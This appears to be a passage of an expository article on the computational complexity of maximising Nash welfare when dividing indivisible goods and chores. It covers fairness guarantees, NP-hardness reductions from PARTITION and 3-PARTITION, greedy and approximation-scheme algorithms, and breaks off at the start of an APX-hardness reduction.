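# The computational complexity of Nash-optimal allocation of indivisible goods and bads

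## What is a Nash-optimal allocation, and what would make it hard to compute?

The fair division of indivisible items is the problem of sharing out things that can't usefully be split, such as houses, paintings, work shifts or household chores, among people who value them differently. It arises in inheritances, divorces and work rotas. For items that people want, one of the leading rules is to choose the allocation that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities. Such an allocation is called *Nash-optimal* because John Nash studied that product in his work on bargaining. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) made the modern case for the rule in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*. Spliddit, a non-profit website that proposes divisions based on the valuations people enter, has used the rule since May 2016.

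The rule is easy to state but hard to carry out, because the number of possible allocations grows exponentially with the number of items, and no known method avoids exponential growth in computation in every case.

### The model

There are $n$ agents and $m$ indivisible items. Agent $i$ assigns a value $v_i(g)$ to each item $g$. An item is a *good* if every agent values it at zero or more. Valuations are *additive*, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. An allocation gives every item to exactly one agent, and agent $i$'s utility is $v_i(A_i)$, where $A_i$ is the bundle that $i$ receives.

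Additivity is restrictive, since it cannot represent a left shoe being worth more alongside the right one. It is practical because additive preferences are much shorter to describe. With thirty items, an additive agent has to supply thirty numbers, whereas an agent with unrestricted preferences would have to supply one for each of about a billion bundles.

The *Nash product* of an allocation is $\prod_i v_i(A_i)$, and its *Nash welfare* is the $n$-th root of that product, the geometric mean of the utilities. Both rank allocations in the same order, and many papers use "Nash welfare" for either. The difference matters only when measuring how far an allocation falls short of the best. Because the logarithm is increasing and turns products into sums, an allocation that maximises the product also maximises $\sum_i \log v_i(A_i)$. This form makes it easier to see that only proportional gains count.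 Raising one agent's utility from 2 to 4 adds as much to the sum as raising another's from 50 to 100.

Suppose Ann and Bob must divide a piano, a desk and a lamp. Ann values them at 10, 4 and 2, and Bob at 6, 3 and 1. Each good can go to either person, so there are eight possible allocations.

| Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | piano, desk, lamp | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
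| piano | desk, lamp | 10 | 4 | **40** | 14 |
| desk | piano, lamp | 4 | 7 | 28 | 11 |
| lamp | piano, desk | 2 | 9 | 18 | 11 |
| piano, desk | lamp | 14 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| piano, lamp | desk | 12 | 3 | 36 | 15 |
| desk, lamp | piano | 6 | 6 | 36 | 12 |
| piano, desk, lamp | nothing | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The Nash optimum gives Ann the piano and Bob the rest. Its Nash welfare is $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.32, and its sum of natural logarithms is about 3.69, against 3.58 for the two runners-up. Other objectives lead to different allocations. The sum of values is largest when Ann gets everything, and the minimum is largest when Bob gets the piano, which gives each of them 6. The product also has the advantage that units do not matter. If Bob triples all his numbers, every product triples and the ranking stays the same, but the sum is now largest when Bob gets everything.

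### Why people want this optimum

An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent values another's bundle above their own. This is impossible with one house and two heirs, so researchers use weaker versions. *Envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1) requires that any envy can be ended by removing some one good from the other agent's bundle. In the example, Bob envies Ann because he values her piano at 6 and his own share at 4, but removing the piano ends his envy. *Envy-freeness up to any good* (EFX) is stricter, because the envy must end whichever good is removed. Hsu (2025), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, illustrates the difference with two one-dollar coins and a five-dollar note. If Alice gets one coin and Bob gets the other coin and the note, the allocation is EF1 because removing the note ends Alice's envy. It is not EFX because she still envies Bob if his coin is removed instead.

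Letting the agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good always gives an EF1 allocation, but some other allocation may be better for someone and worse for nobody. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no such improvement exists. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that for additive goods every Nash-optimal allocation is both EF1 and Pareto efficient, and the proof is short.

Efficiency is immediate when the best product is positive, because an improvement for one agent at nobody's expense would raise it. For EF1, suppose that Bob, holding bundle $B$, envies Ann, holding bundle $A$, even after the removal of any one good from $A$. Among the goods in $A$ that Bob values, take the good $g$ with the smallest ratio $v_A(g)/v_B(g)$, that is, the one that costs Ann least for each unit of value it brings Bob. Moving $g$ to Bob multiplies the Nash product by

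$$\left(1-\frac{v_A(g)}{v_A(A)}\right)\left(1+\frac{v_B(g)}{v_B(B)}\right),$$

which exceeds 1 exactly when

$$\frac{v_A(g)}{v_B(g)}\,\bigl(v_B(B)+v_B(g)\bigr) < v_A(A).$$

Since $g$ has the smallest ratio in the bundle, its ratio is at most the overall one, $v_A(A)/v_B(A)$. Since Bob would still envy Ann if $g$ were removed from her bundle, $v_B(B)+v_B(g) < v_B(A)$. Multiplying these two bounds gives the inequality. The move would therefore raise the product, so the allocation was not optimal.

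A complaint from a Spliddit user in January 2016 shows the benefit of maximizing the product. The user, who had more than thirty pieces of furniture to divide with his three brothers, tried the demo with three people and five goods that everyone valued equally. The site's earlier algorithm gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. If each good is worth 1, that division has product 3, while the more even split of two, two and one has product 4.

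The theorem guarantees only EF1. *Almost Envy Freeness and Welfare Efficiency in Fair Division with Goods* (Aleksandrov, 2018) showed that the Nash optimum is also EFX when all agents have identical valuations, but it need not be when valuations differ. For additive goods and more than three agents, it is not known whether an EFX allocation always exists. The best general guarantee is from *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (HV, 2026), which shows that some allocation always gives each agent at least 0.6477 times its value for any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. Without additivity, an EFX allocation may not exist, as *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) shows with a counterexample of three agents and eight goods.

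A rule is *welfarist* if it scores each allocation by some function of the agents' utilities alone and picks one with the highest score. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) showed that, among rules whose score is a sum of one function applied to each utility, only Nash welfare guarantees EF1. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) removed the restriction to sums. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, October 2026) weakened the fairness requirement as well, proving that for every number of agents $n \ge 2$ and every fixed $k$, no other welfarist rule guarantees even envy-freeness up to $k$ goods. The same holds for proportionality up to $k$ goods, under which each agent would reach a $1/n$ share of the total, by their own valuation, after receiving at most $k$ more goods.

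The argument needs only a pile of $nL$ identical goods, each worth $x_i/L$ to agent $i$. Under proportionality up to $k$ goods, everyone must get at least $L-k$ of them, so as $L$ grows the utilities approach $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and the score at that point must be at least as high as at any other division of the pile. So raising one agent's utility by a tiny percentage and lowering another's by the same percentage never raises the score. Compounding many such steps, in both directions, shows that multiplying one utility by any positive number and dividing another by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so the score depends only on the product of the utilities.

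The result assumes a score that is continuous and strictly increasing for positive utilities, and it applies to instances where everyone can get something of value. It covers only welfarist rules, and Suksompong noted that many other kinds of rules achieve both EF1 and Pareto efficiency. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) shows that if all values are whole numbers, the Nash rule is no longer unique even among rules that maximize a sum of scores. Whole-number values arise in practice, since Spliddit asks each user to divide 1,000 points among the goods.

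### When someone must end with nothing

With three heirs and two paintings, at least one heir gets nothing, so every allocation has product zero (or minus infinity in the logarithmic form). Maximising the product alone would therefore rank giving two heirs a painting each no higher than giving both paintings to one of them. To avoid this, Caragiannis and colleagues define the rule in two stages. The first finds a largest possible set of agents who can all have positive utility at once, and the second maximises the product over that set alone, leaving the others with nothing. If several sets tie for largest, the EF1 and efficiency theorem holds whichever is chosen. The second stage is the hard one to compute. The first only requires matching as many agents as possible with a good of their own that they value.

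### Bads

A *bad*, or chore, is an item that agents would rather avoid, so its utility is negative. Its *cost* is the same number with the sign reversed, so an agent with utility −3 for washing up has a cost of 3. For bads, EF1 requires that an agent's envy disappear after removing some bad from their own bundle, and EFX requires that it disappear whichever bad is removed.

The Nash product does not extend well to bads. Utilities of −3 and −5 multiply to +15, but adding a third agent with a negative utility makes the product negative. When every utility is negative, the sign therefore depends on whether the number of agents is even. For this reason, *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) restricts the objective to non-negative utilities. Multiplying costs instead gives a *cost product* that is never negative, but it is zero whenever one agent does no work, and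 researchers have tried both maximising and minimising it.

### What "hard to compute" means

Each of the $m$ items can go to any of the $n$ agents, so there are $n^m$ allocations. *Brute force* means checking them all. Ann and Bob's three items have only $2^3 = 8$ allocations. The four brothers' thirty pieces of furniture have $4^{30}$, a little over $10^{18}$. A computer that checked a billion allocations a second would need about 36 years to check them all, and about 146 years if there were one more piece.

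An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input, here the $n \times m$ values written out in digits. Computer scientists treat a problem as solvable at scale only if it has such an algorithm. With thirty items, for example, an algorithm that takes $m^3$ steps takes 27,000.

Any claim that no polynomial-time algorithm exists depends on an unproved belief. For many problems, a proposed solution is quick to check even if it seems slow to find. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use the example of a Sudoku. The same is true of Nash welfare. Given an allocation and a target, anyone can add up the values in each bundle, multiply the totals, and see whether the product reaches the target. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and P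 is the class of those that are also quick to solve. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove this is a *reduction*, a quick translation of every instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an instance of the new one. As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly settled whether P equals NP, and most computer scientists believe that it does not. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

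NP-hard problems differ in whether they stay hard when the numbers in the input are small. Suppose Ann and Bob agree on every value. The most even split then gives the highest product, and an algorithm can find it by listing every total that some bundle reaches, updating the list item by item. With thirty items and a total of 1,000 points, this takes about 30,000 steps. If each value has twenty digits, the input is only a few lines longer, but every bundle may have a different total. The list can then grow to $2^{30}$ entries, about a billion, which is no better than brute force. Such an algorithm is *pseudo-polynomial*, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but not in their number of digits. A problem is *strongly NP-hard* if it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small, and it then has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P equals NP. Maximising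 Nash welfare for goods is strongly NP-hard in general.

Hardness means that no method can be fast on every instance, but it leaves open how often the slow instances occur. Caragiannis and colleagues wrote a solver for valuations in Spliddit's 1,000-point format that took under thirty seconds on instances with 50 people and 150 goods, which have roughly $10^{255}$ allocations. Other exact methods they tried failed to solve instances with 5 people and 15 goods within a minute.

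The other option is to accept an allocation that is not optimal. An algorithm has *approximation factor* $\alpha$ if it always reaches at least $1/\alpha$ of the optimal Nash welfare, so a factor of 1 is exact. Nash welfare is measured here as a geometric mean because the product would exaggerate the loss. With ten agents, a factor of 2 in the geometric mean is a factor of 1,024 in the product. *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (2026) gives the best known factor for a polynomial-time algorithm with additive goods. That factor is slightly below $e^{1/e} \approx 1.445$, which guarantees a little over 69% of the optimum.

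Some problems can be approximated as closely as one likes. A *polynomial-time approximation scheme* (PTAS) reaches a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in polynomial time, but the exponent may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, a PTAS may take $m^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps, which is $30^{100}$ for thirty items and one per cent accuracy. A *fully* polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must also run in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. If it takes $(m/\varepsilon)^3$ steps, the same case needs 27 billion, which a computer can easily do. A problem is *APX-hard* if there is some constant above 1 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below it unless P equals NP, so an APX-hard problem has neither kind of scheme unless P equals NP. Maximising Nash welfare is APX-hard for goods when agents have different additive valuations.

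A near-optimal allocation can also lack the fairness that makes the optimum attractive. If two people share 100 identical coins, a split of 52 to 48 has Nash welfare 49.96, which is within a factor of about 1.0008 of the best possible 50. But the split is not EF1, because removing one coin from the richer person's share still leaves 51, more than the other person's 48.

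## Why is the best allocation hard to find even when everyone agrees on the values?

When all agents agree on the value of each good, every allocation has the same total value. Every allocation is therefore Pareto efficient, and the Nash product depends only on how evenly the total is divided. Finding the most even division is still NP-hard for two agents, and strongly NP-hard when the number of agents can grow, but a division within about 6% of the best can be found quickly by hand.

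### Two agents and an even split

Suppose Ann and Bob agree on all the values, and the goods are worth $S$ in total. If Ann's bundle is worth $x$, Bob's is worth $S-x$, and the product is

$$x(S-x)=\frac{S^2}{4}-\left(x-\frac{S}{2}\right)^2.$$

The product is at most $S^2/4$, and it equals $S^2/4$ only when $x=S/2$. Maximising it means dividing the goods so that $x$ is as close to $S/2$ as possible.

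Goods worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 add up to 16. If Ann gets the 5 and the 3 and Bob gets the 4 and both 2s, each has 8, and the product is 64, the largest possible for a total of 16. Goods worth 5, 5, 3 and 1 add up to 14, so the product can't exceed 49, but no bundle is worth exactly 7. The best division gives one person 8 and the other 6, for a product of 48.

PARTITION is the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Richard Karp proved it NP-hard in 1972. PARTITION reduces to finding a Nash-optimal allocation if each number becomes a good that Ann and Bob both value at that number. The largest possible product of their total values equals $S^2/4$, where $S$ is the sum of the list, exactly when the numbers split evenly. A polynomial-time algorithm for the Nash optimum would therefore solve PARTITION in polynomial time, and no such algorithm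 exists unless P equals NP.

Inoue and Kobayashi (2022), in *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization*, draw the same conclusion from SUBSET SUM, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. PARTITION is the case where the target is half the total.

The hardness result for identical additive valuations goes back to the first papers on the complexity of this objective. *Greedy Algorithms for Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019) credits it to three of them, by Ramezani and Endriss, by Roos and Rothe, and by Nguyen, Nguyen, Roos and Rothe. *Greedy Algorithms for Maximizing Nash Social Welfare* (Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish, 2018) attributes the reduction from PARTITION to Roos and Rothe.

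This hardness depends on the values having many digits. When the values are small, we can find the best split quickly by listing every total a bundle can reach, as in the previous section. A similar dynamic program works for any fixed number of agents.

### Many agents and small numbers

With $n$ agents, each entry in the list must record a total for every agent, so the list grows exponentially with $n$. Better bookkeeping cannot avoid this in general, and the proof uses 3-PARTITION, a relative of PARTITION. The input to 3-PARTITION is $3n$ whole numbers that add up to $nB$, each strictly between $B/4$ and $B/2$, and the question is whether they split into $n$ groups that each add up to $B$. Garey and Johnson showed in the 1970s that the problem stays NP-hard even when $B$ is no larger than some fixed power of $n$.

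The reduction again turns numbers into goods, this time for $n$ agents who agree on every value. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average, and equals it only when all the numbers are equal. The average utility is always $nB/n=B$, so the Nash welfare is at most $B$, and it equals $B$ only if every agent gets exactly $B$. Each good is worth more than $B/4$ and less than $B/2$, so a bundle worth $B$ must contain exactly three goods. The optimum therefore reaches $B$ exactly when the answer to the 3-PARTITION question is yes.

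For three agents and $B=20$, each of the nine goods must be worth between 6 and 9. If their values are 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, dividing them into 6+6+8, 6+6+8 and 6+7+7 gives every agent 20, for a product of 8,000. If the values are 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 9, the total is also 60, but no bundle containing the 9 can be worth exactly 20, because adding the two least valuable goods brings it to 21. The best division is then 21, 20 and 19, with product 7,980.

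3-PARTITION is hard even when its numbers are small, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for the Nash optimum would solve those hard instances in polynomial time, and no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. Aleksandrov states this result for instances with more goods than agents. The result requires the number of agents to be part of the input, because the dynamic program runs in pseudo-polynomial time when that number is fixed.

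The same instances rule out an FPTAS. Utilities are whole numbers, so when no perfect division exists, at best one agent gets $B+1$, another gets $B-1$ and everyone else gets $B$, as in the example. The product is then at most $B^n(1-1/B^2)$, and the Nash welfare is below $B$ by a factor of more than $1+1/(nB^2)$. An FPTAS run with $\varepsilon=1/(nB^2)$ would therefore have to find a perfect division whenever one exists, because any other allocation would miss the guarantee. Its running time would be polynomial in $n$ and $nB^2$, so when $B$ is polynomial in $n$, it would solve 3-PARTITION in polynomial time.

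### Moving one good

What makes this case nearly easy is a single calculation. Suppose a richer agent has utility $U$ and a poorer one has $u$, and a good worth $v$ moves from the richer to the poorer. The product of their two utilities changes by

$$(U-v)(u+v)-Uu=v\,(U-u-v).$$

The move raises the product exactly when the good is worth less than the gap between the two agents.

This also proves Aleksandrov's result that every Nash-optimal allocation is EFX when valuations are identical. If an allocation is not EFX, some agent with utility $u$ still envies another with utility $U$ after the removal of a good worth $v$, so $u<U-v$. Moving that good to the envious agent then raises the product, because $U-u-v$ is positive, so the allocation was not optimal. This argument applies when everyone can get something. If there are fewer goods than agents, the two-stage rule gives each good to a different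 agent, and removing an agent's only good ends all envy of that agent. The argument fails when valuations differ, because the good may be worth much more to its present owner than to the envious agent.

Inoue and Kobayashi use the calculation to narrow down which allocations can be optimal. Let $\mu$ be the average utility, $S/n$. In an optimal allocation, a good worth at least $\mu$ must be its owner's only good. If the owner had another good worth $v$, then $U-v$ would be at least $\mu$, somebody else would have less than $\mu$, and moving the other good to that person would raise the product. An algorithm can therefore give such a good to one agent, remove both from the problem, recompute the average and repeat. In every optimal allocation, each agent's utility is also within $v_{\max}$ of the average, where $v_{\max}$ is the value of the most valuable good.

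### The greedy algorithm

The natural way to spread goods evenly is to hand them out from largest to smallest, giving each to whoever has least so far. Barman and colleagues analysed this procedure, which is greedy because each step takes the largest immediate gain. Giving a good worth $v$ to an agent with utility $u$ multiplies the product by $1+v/u$, which is largest for the poorest agent. On the goods worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, the procedure runs as follows.

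| Good | Goes to | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ann | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Bob | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Bob | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | Ann | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | Ann (tie) | 9 | 7 |

The product is 63, and the optimum is 64. An even split needs the 5 and the 3 together, but the procedure gave the 3, the third good, to Bob because he had less at that point, and it never takes a good back. This lowers Nash welfare by a factor of $\sqrt{64/63}$, or about 1.008. The loss is slightly larger for goods worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Greedy ends at 7 and 5, with product 35, while the split into 3+3 and 2+2+2 has product 36, a factor of about 1.014.

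The procedure is fast. It sorts the goods once and then finds the poorest agent once per good, which takes on the order of $m\log m+mn$ steps for $m$ goods and $n$ agents.

Barman and colleagues prove their guarantee in two parts. They first show that the greedy allocation is always EFX. Each good goes to the poorest agent, so nobody envied that agent's bundle before the good was added. Goods are assigned in descending order of value, so the new good is the smallest in the bundle. Removing it leaves a bundle that nobody envied, and removing any other good leaves even less. Until this agent receives another good, only the other agents' bundles grow, so no new envy towards this bundle can arise. When the agent does receive another good, the same argument applies.

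They then show that every EFX allocation has Nash welfare within a factor of 1.061 of the optimum. Let $\ell$ be the poorest agent's utility. If an agent holds two or more goods worth $U$ in total, the least valuable is worth at most $U/2$, so removing it leaves at least $U/2$. Under EFX, what remains is worth at most $\ell$, so $U\le 2\ell$. Any agent with more than $2\ell$ must therefore hold a single large good. These agents do not add to the loss, because the best allocation would also give each of these goods to an agent who receives nothing else.

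Everyone else has a utility between $\ell$ and $2\ell$. Write their average as $\alpha\ell$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. No reallocation of their goods can give a geometric mean above $\alpha\ell$, even if the goods could be cut into pieces. For a given average, the geometric mean is lowest when utilities sit at the two ends of the range, with a fraction $\alpha-1$ of the agents at $2\ell$ and the rest at $\ell$. It is then $\ell\cdot 2^{\alpha-1}$, so the loss is at most

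$$\frac{\alpha}{2^{\alpha-1}}.$$

This is largest at $\alpha=1/\ln 2\approx 1.44$, where it equals $2/(e\ln 2)\approx 1.0615$, which the paper gives as 1.061. So in the worst case for an EFX allocation, about 44% of the agents have twice as much as the others.

The paper's example of near-tightness has two agents, two large goods worth $k$ each, and $k$ small goods worth 1 each. One agent takes both large goods, for a utility of $2k$, and the other takes all the small ones, for a utility of $k$. This allocation is EFX because removing either large good leaves both agents with $k$. If $k$ is even, the optimum gives each agent $3k/2$. With $k=4$, the products of the utilities are 32 and 36. For every even $k$, the optimum's geometric mean is larger by a factor of $3/(2\sqrt2)$, about 1.0607.

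Using more agents closes the remaining gap. Suppose nine agents share eight goods worth 9 each and forty-five goods worth 1 each. Giving four agents two large goods each and the other five agents nine small goods each is an EFX allocation, with bundles worth 18 and 9. An even division gives everyone 13, so the factor is 1.0615 to four decimal places.

Greedy avoids both mistakes and solves these two instances exactly, because it gives the large goods to different agents and then uses the small ones to even out the agents' totals. The examples show that EFX alone cannot guarantee a factor better than 1.061, but greedy's worst case could be much better than that.

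The bound also applies to any other rule that produces EFX allocations in this setting. The *leximin* rule maximises the smallest utility, then the second smallest, and so on. Plaut and Roughgarden proved that its allocations are EFX when valuations are identical, and Aleksandrov and Walsh noted that its Nash welfare is therefore within a factor of 1.061 of the best. They also proved the same factor for a greedy algorithm on bads when all agents agree on the costs and the aim is to maximise their product.

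### Goods with only a few different values

The 3-PARTITION proof needs many different numbers, all of them small. But when agents have identical valuations and the number $k$ of distinct values is a constant, *Tractable Fragments of the Maximum Nash Welfare Problem* (Garg, Husić and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm, however large the values are.

Goods of equal value are interchangeable, so a bundle can be described by how many goods of each value it contains. This is a list of $k$ counts, each between 0 and $m$, so there are at most $(m+1)^k$ different bundles to consider instead of $2^m$. The algorithm arranges these lists in layers, one per agent. A point in layer $i$ records what the first $i$ agents have taken in total. A link from a point in layer $i-1$ to a point in layer $i$ represents the bundle that agent $i$ takes, weighted by that bundle's value. Every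 route from "nothing taken" to "everything taken" is an allocation, and the product of its weights is the allocation's Nash product. Links only go from one layer to the next, so the algorithm can find the best route in one pass through the layers, keeping the best product for each point.

Suppose the four brothers of the previous section agreed on a rating from one to five for each of their thirty pieces of furniture, with six pieces at each rating. Each count is between 0 and 6, so a layer has $7^5=16{,}807$ points. Processing all the links between layers takes about 34 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second, whereas brute force would take 36 years.

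If all thirty values were different, the same construction would need $2^{30}$ points in each layer and $3^{30}$ (about 200 trillion) links between two full layers. The algorithm would still work, but its running time would be exponential again. It therefore does not conflict with the hardness of 3-PARTITION, where the number of distinct values grows with the number of agents.

Garg and colleagues also proved the result for agents with unequal entitlements, such as when one heir is due twice as much as another. The objective is then a weighted geometric mean, in which each agent's utility is raised to the power of their entitlement, and the weights on the links change accordingly.

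### Getting arbitrarily close

An exact algorithm for few distinct values can also help approximate the best allocation when there are many, by rounding the values until few remain and solving the rounded problem exactly. Nguyen and Rothe published a PTAS for identical valuations in 2014 that works this way. Garg and colleagues trace the method to a scheme for scheduling jobs on identical machines, where the aim is also to balance loads.

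The exact step needs a constant number of sizes, so the scheme treats large, medium and tiny goods differently. Rounding every value to a power of $1+\delta$ would keep the error in each bundle and in the geometric mean to at most $\delta$, but the number of such powers grows with the number of digits in the input. Each good worth at least the average $\mu$ forms a bundle by itself, as shown above. Of the rest, the scheme rounds those worth more than $\delta\mu$ in steps of $\delta^2\mu$, which leaves at most about $1/\delta^2$ sizes and changes each value by at most a fraction $\delta$. It pools the tiny goods and cuts the pool into lumps worth $\delta\mu$ each. Replacing the lumps with real tiny goods afterwards changes a bundle's value by roughly one lump. This change is small relative to the bundle because, as Inoue and Kobayashi prove, every optimal bundle is worth more than $\mu/2$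 once the large goods have been allocated.

A bundle worth less than $2\mu$ contains at most about $2/\delta$ of these rounded goods, so the number of possible kinds of bundle depends only on $\delta$. Deciding how many agents get each kind is then an integer program, a problem of choosing whole numbers subject to linear constraints. Its objective is linear because the logarithm of the product is a sum. Hendrik Lenstra's algorithm solves integer programs in polynomial time when the number of unknowns is fixed.

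So with identical valuations, the optimum can be approximated within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in polynomial time for every fixed $\varepsilon$, whereas the general problem is APX-hard. But Barman and colleagues point out that the running time of such schemes often scales poorly. For example, the later scheme of Garg and colleagues, which extends the PTAS to unequal entitlements, guarantees a factor of $(1+8\delta)/(1-8\delta)$ with up to $(m+1)^{1/\delta^2}$ rounded bundles per layer. To match greedy's 1.061, $\delta$ has to be about $1/270$, which puts the exponent above 70,000. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual number of bundles can be far smaller, since thirty goods have only about a billion. Even so, greedy is the more practical choice for dividing a real inheritance.

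A PTAS may lose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, which is a lot when each agent's share consists of many small goods. Inoue and Kobayashi's additive scheme loses at most $\varepsilon v_{\max}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the value of the most valuable good. Suppose four people share a thousand goods worth 5,000 in total and at most 10 each. The average share is 1,250, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ a PTAS may lose up to 12.5 and the additive scheme up to 0.1.

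Their algorithm first hands out the goods worth at least the average. Each remaining agent's utility in the optimum lies within $v_{\max}$ of the new average, so the algorithm divides that range with $2/\varepsilon$ marks spaced $\varepsilon v_{\max}$ apart and guesses the mark nearest to each agent's utility. Because the agents are interchangeable, a guess is just the number of agents at each mark, so there are at most $(n+1)^{2/\varepsilon}$ guesses. For each guess, the algorithm calls a procedure by Buchem and colleagues, which either shows that no allocation matches the guessed utilities or returns one that misses each of them by at most $\varepsilon v_{\max}$. The algorithm keeps the best allocation. Its running time is $(nm/\varepsilon)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$.

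Unless P equals NP, the error of a polynomial-time approximation algorithm has to scale with the values. If such an algorithm always came within 1 of the optimal Nash welfare, we could multiply every value by a huge number, run the algorithm and divide the result by the same number. The error would then be smaller than any nonzero difference between two allocations, so the answer would be exact. The number needs only polynomially many digits, so this would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. An additive scheme also cannot run in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ unless P equals NP, because it could then solve the 3-PARTITION instances above.

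The additive scheme improves on simpler methods by less than the comparison with a PTAS suggests. Greedy's utilities all lie within $v_{\max}$ of one another, and the loss from a spread of that size is at most about $v_{\max}^2/(8\mu)$ when the goods are small compared with a share. For the thousand goods this is 0.01, a tenth of the loss the additive scheme allows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the additive scheme has a better guarantee than greedy only when the largest good is worth more than about 8% of an average share.

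### Exact answers in exponential time

For two agents whose values have many digits, the exact optimum can still be found much faster than by checking all $2^m$ bundles. The standard method is *meet-in-the-middle*. The post *a 2010 algorithm for the knapsack problem* (2010), on Richard Lipton's blog, describes how to use it to test whether some bundle is worth exactly a target $b$. The method splits the goods into two halves, lists every total the first half can produce, and lists $b$ minus every total for the second half. Such a bundle exists if and only if the two lists share a value, which can be checked by sorting them.

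For the goods worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, the target is 8, half the total value. The 5 and the 4 produce the totals 0, 4, 5 and 9. The other three goods produce 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and subtracting these from 8 gives 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Both lists contain 4 and 5. The match at 4 gives Ann the goods worth 4, 2 and 2, and the match at 5 gives her those worth 5 and 3, so both describe the same even split with the bundles swapped. If there is no match, a scan through the two sorted lists finds the total closest to half. With thirty goods, each list has at most $2^{15}=32{,}768$ entries, while there are about a billion possible bundles. With sixty goods, each list can have up to about a billion entries.

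The running time is roughly $2^{m/2}$, and improving on it took about half a century. *Subset Sum in Time $2^{n/2}$/poly(n)* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gave the first worst-case improvement. It leaves the exponent unchanged but divides the running time by slightly more than $\sqrt m$, which is a factor of about eight for sixty goods, ignoring constants.

In October 2026, Ye and Li proved in *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026) that an algorithm can solve SUBSET SUM in time $O(2^{0.499999m})$. They build on work by Randolph and Węgrzycki, who write a solution as a combination of two partial solutions. Ye and Li chose the partial solutions so that testing which pairs fit together is exactly the *partial match* problem, the problem of finding strings that agree with a pattern containing blanks. Any real speedup for partial match, on strings and patterns of the right kind, then brings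 the exponent below one half. An unreleased OpenAI model went further, with an algorithm that takes $O(2^{0.49m})$ time. Lance Fortnow lists the model's paper in his *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the manuscripts that OpenAI posted that month.

These algorithms decide whether some bundle has exactly a given value, and so whether an even split exists. If none does, a modest number of runs still finds the closest one. Dividing all values by a power of two and then rounding down lowers a bundle's total by less than $m$ units on the new scale, so one run on the rounded values covers a whole range of original totals. With coarse scales in the middle of a range and fine ones near its ends, about $m\log S$ runs decide whether any bundle's value falls inside it. A binary search over ranges that end at $S/2$ then finds the optimum, so the exponent of 0.49 also holds for maximizing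 the Nash welfare of two agents with the same values.

The saving is small at any realistic size. If the hidden constants are the same, going from $2^{0.5m}$ to $2^{0.49m}$ halves the work for a hundred goods, while an exponent of 0.499999 needs a million goods to halve it. The result matters because it shows that the exponent can go below one half, though no one knows how much lower it can go.

Until late October, the *exponential-time hypothesis* was widely accepted. It says that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it held, SUBSET SUM would take time exponential in the number of items. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a proof in late October that the hypothesis is false, with a computer-checked version. Lower bounds for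 SUBSET SUM that rest on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. The new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, and it does not directly yield a faster algorithm for SUBSET SUM. The hardness results obtained by reduction from PARTITION and 3-PARTITION are unaffected, because they assume only that P differs from NP.

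## How close to the optimum can a fast algorithm get when agents differ?

A polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the maximum Nash welfare when all agents value the goods identically. When their values differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 93% of the maximum unless P equals NP, and the best known one guarantees slightly over 69%.

### Turning one gap into another

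The hard instances built from 3-PARTITION cannot rule out approximation, because an allocation that misses the perfect division by one unit still has nearly optimal Nash welfare. Ruling out approximation within some constant factor requires a *gap reduction*, which maps "yes" instances of an NP-hard problem to allocation problems with a high optimal Nash welfare, and "no" instances to ones whose optimum is lower by a constant factor. A fast algorithm with a guarantee better than that factor could tell the two apart and so solve the NP-hard problem.

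Lee (2015), in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items*, gave the first gap reduction for this problem, starting from Vertex Cover. A *vertex cover* of a network is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. Chlebík and Chlebíková had already proved that, among networks with $N$ nodes and exactly three links at each node, it is NP-hard to distinguish those that have a cover of at most $0.5103N$ nodes from those in which every cover needs at least $0.5155N$.

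Lee creates one agent for each node, one agent for each link, and the following goods.

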